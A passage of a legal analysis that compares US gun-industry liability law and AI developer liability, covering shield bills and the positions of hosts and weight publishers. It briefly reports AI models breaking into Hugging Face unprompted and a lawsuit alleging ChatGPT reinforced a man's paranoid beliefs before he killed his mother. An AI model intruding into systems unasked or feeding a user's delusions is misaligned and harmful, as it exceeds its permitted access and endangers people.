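Most of the later disputes concern the exception for violations of sales and marketing law. In 2008, a federal appeals court held that the exception did not cover New York's general criminal nuisance law. Suits based on specific gun laws were more successful. In 2012, a New York court let an injured student sue over a gun from a dealer who had sold 87 handguns to a trafficker in one transaction.

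The families of people murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 sued Remington under a consumer protection law. They argued that its advertising had promoted the Bushmaster rifle for "waging war and killing human beings" and had influenced the gunman's choice of weapon. Connecticut's Supreme Court let the claim proceed in 2019. Remington had gone bankrupt twice by the time its insurers agreed in 2022 to pay $73 million, so the families might have collected little without the insurance. Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the advertising had contributed to the shooting.

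A 2021 New York law was meant to satisfy the same exception. It requires gun companies to use "reasonable controls" against theft, trafficking and illegal sales, and lets officials and members of the public sue. A federal appeals court upheld the law in July 2025 but left room for challenges to particular uses, according to JURIST's *US federal appeals court upholds New York law allowing lawsuits* (2025). Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result but accused the legislature of having "contrived" a broad nuisance law for a single industry.

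In June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the gun industry's appeal against New York's law (Insurance Journal, *Supreme Court Nixes Challenge to New York Law*, 2026). This leaves the law in force but does not endorse it. New York says at least nine states have passed such laws. Everytown Law, which represents victims of gun violence, says survivors of the Buffalo mass shooting have brought claims under New York's law.

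### Mexico's lawsuit

Mexico sued seven American gun makers in 2021, alleging that they had helped dealers make illegal sales that armed Mexican drug cartels. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that aiding and abetting a crime requires an affirmative act and intent to help it succeed, so a merchant isn't an accomplice merely because it knows that some customers will misuse its goods.

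Kagan compared two earlier cases. In one, a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine as a typical doctor bought. The pharmacy also offered him discounts and ignored official warnings, so it was an accomplice. In the other, Twitter and other social media companies knew that supporters of the terrorist group ISIS used their platforms and did not do enough to remove them. The companies were not accomplices, because they had offered the same service to everyone and then stood by.

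The Court thought the gun makers were more like Twitter. Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that the gun makers had assisted, and even making guns with removable serial numbers did not show that they intended to help criminals. An AI developer could make a similar argument about removable safeguards.

However, Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting only because the 2005 Act had blocked its negligence claims. The Court did not decide whether the makers' conduct was a proximate cause of the violence. Someone suing an AI developer for negligence must show that the developer owed a duty of reasonable care and failed to meet it, but not that it wanted the crime to succeed.

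AI companies will probably also cite *Cox v. Sony*, a copyright case from March 2026. The Supreme Court held that an internet provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to infringement, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The ruling doesn't govern negligence claims over injuries. Even under this test, which is lenient toward defendants, a company that removed a model's refusals and advertised the modified model to fraudsters would probably lose.

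### Why safer guns did not arrive

Liability is supposed to encourage companies to make safer products. Blocher and Buccafusco's *Technologies of Violence* (2025) examines why this has worked so poorly for "smart guns", which only an authorised user can fire. Such guns could prevent some shootings by children and thieves. Hardly any reached the shops, even though the US Justice Department gave developers more than $12 million between 1997 and 2014, and one company built a pistol that fired hundreds of times without failing to recognise its user.

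Blocher and Buccafusco think the 2005 Act is part of the reason. People can still sue if a gun goes off by itself, but courts generally reject claims that a gun is defective because it lacks a safety feature. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has no power over guns either. After a 12-year-old opened a faulty gun safe and was fatally shot with the gun inside, the agency announced a recall of more than 60,000 safes, but it could not have ordered any change to the gun. Makers of flammable pyjamas, by contrast, improved their products after people sued.

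A New Jersey law meant to promote smart guns may also have held them back. Passed in 2002, it barred shops from selling any other new handguns once a smart gun had been on sale for three years. Gun owners saw this as a step towards a ban and turned against anyone who tried to sell a smart gun. A shop owner in Maryland received death threats. New Jersey later replaced the mandate with a requirement that shops stock one smart gun.

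Neither law can fully explain why gun makers stopped developing smart guns, because Colt ended its research in 2000, before New Jersey's mandate and five years before the federal immunity. That same year, the city lawsuits helped push Smith & Wesson into agreeing with the Clinton administration to develop smart guns, but it abandoned the work after losing a huge share of its sales to a customer boycott. Blocher and Buccafusco concede that a small group of hostile buyers may have mattered as much as the New Jersey law.

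Developers of open models face some of the same pressures. Resistance to tampering mostly protects strangers, so users have little reason to pay for it, and many choose open weights because they want to alter them. The possibility of a lawsuit still gives developers a reason to invest in it, and immunity would weaken that reason. Lawmakers could also easily repeat New Jersey's mistake by requiring every developer to adopt a tamper-resistant method as soon as one company demonstrated it. The companies best able to develop the method might then prefer not to.

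Exempting existing products can also weaken a rule. From 2013, California required new models of semiautomatic pistol to stamp identifying marks on spent cartridges, but exempted models already on its approved list. Manufacturers kept selling the exempt models. An AI developer would find it harder to avoid a rule this way, because customers lose interest in an old AI model within months.

### Hosts, publishers and dealers

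A company that hosts a model is roughly like a gun dealer, because it can turn away a suspicious customer. If it publishes the weights instead, it knows even less about its users than a gun maker does, since a gun maker at least knows its distributors.

| Party | What it can know about the criminal | What it can do after a warning sign | Likeliest claim against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun dealer | Identity, background check, behaviour in the shop | Refuse the sale | Negligent entrustment |
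| Gun maker | Usually nothing, though it may learn which dealers break the law | Stop supplying a distributor or dealer | Violation of a sales or marketing law |
| Host of a model | Account details and requests | Block requests, close the account, call the police | Negligence in continuing the service |
| Publisher of weights | Usually nothing | Nothing about copies already downloaded | Negligence in publishing |

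Courts would have to extend negligent entrustment to cover a host, because the rule developed around physical things such as cars and guns. Ordinary negligence fits more easily. If a customer asked for help planning an attack on a named hospital, and the host's staff read the request but left the account open, a jury could well find the host negligent.

An automated warning is much weaker evidence. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning violence. Its detection software correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. Only about one in 1,100 flagged users would be planning violence. A host that reported every flagged user would expose about 100,000 innocent people to the police, so courts should consider whether the host checked more closely and what it learned.

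A rule based only on what a host knew would also give companies a reason not to look for misuse. A duty of reasonable monitoring, similar to New York's requirement that gun companies have reasonable controls, would avoid this. It would have little effect on a publisher of weights, which has no users to monitor.

After a man killed his mother and himself, her estate sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid belief that she was plotting against him. If that is true, ChatGPT did more than help him carry out a plan he already had. OpenAI can argue that his crime caused her death, and the estate can respond that ChatGPT's design contributed to the crime.

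### Harm without a criminal user

Some AI incidents involve no criminal user. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, nobody had asked them to, so there was no third party to blame. The nearest comparison is a gun that fires by itself. Blocher and Buccafusco report that more than 100 people allege their Sig Sauer P320 pistols did this. The 2005 Act lets such people sue over a defect.

Even with the same immunity as the gun industry, AI developers could therefore still be liable when their models attack someone unprompted. A developer that runs the model itself could also be liable for careless testing, whether or not a court considers the model a product. If an open model was running on someone else's machine, the developer would probably argue that the user's fine-tuning or instructions caused the behaviour, and without records the victim might be unable to prove otherwise.

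### Proposals to shield AI developers

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for a model's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the model to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model and its testing, and a specification of how the model should behave.

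*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, argues that professionals should check what a model tells them and remain responsible for their advice, and that the bill is not "blanket immunity". The disclosures would help professionals make those checks. But a doctor can't find every fault in a model by reading its documentation, and the developer is better placed to fix a fault that affects thousands of patients. In case A, the immunity could leave the hospital and its doctors paying for an error in the triage tool. The immunity would not help a developer if a criminal used its model, because a criminal isn't a professional serving a client.

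Illinois considered a liability shield for AI developers that would cover criminal misuse. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill, SB 3444, in February 2026, and OpenAI backed it. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million in computing would not be liable for "critical harms" if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. According to Quartz (2026), critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, $1 billion of property damage, and a bad actor's use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

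SB 3444 is less generous than the gun industry's immunity in one respect, because a reckless developer would still be liable. Senator Carl Levin proposed a similar exception to gun makers' immunity for recklessness or gross negligence, but Congress left it out of the 2005 Act. SB 3444 is also more generous in another way, since its definition of critical harm doesn't always require a criminal.

The size threshold also has the strange effect that a developer could owe less when more people are hurt. A developer whose ordinary carelessness led to serious injuries for 99 people, with damages of $2 million each, could owe $198 million, but it could owe nothing if the same carelessness injured one more person.

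Supporters of a shield can argue that the law shouldn't bankrupt a careful company over a crime it didn't commit, and that fear of lawsuits would discourage developers from publishing useful models. It would discourage universities and small companies most, although SB 3444's cost threshold would leave nearly all of them unprotected. A shield would also give developers a reason to publish safety reports. But a developer could qualify by publishing a report that describes weak precautions, and would then not be liable for ordinary negligence in the cases where the harm is greatest.

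Gun makers' experience gives this objection some support. One study that the Congressional Research Service cites found that handgun production and sales rose after the 2005 Act, and concluded that the Act had contributed to the rise. Many other things affected gun sales in those years, so the size of the Act's effect is uncertain.

Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass because it was so weak on corporate liability. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable if their models seriously harmed children. In July, Illinois enacted a third bill, SB 315, which requires annual audits. An independent audit would be a better condition for a liability shield than a report the developer writes about itself, but only if the auditor judged whether the precautions were good enough, which auditors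 under SB 315 do not do.
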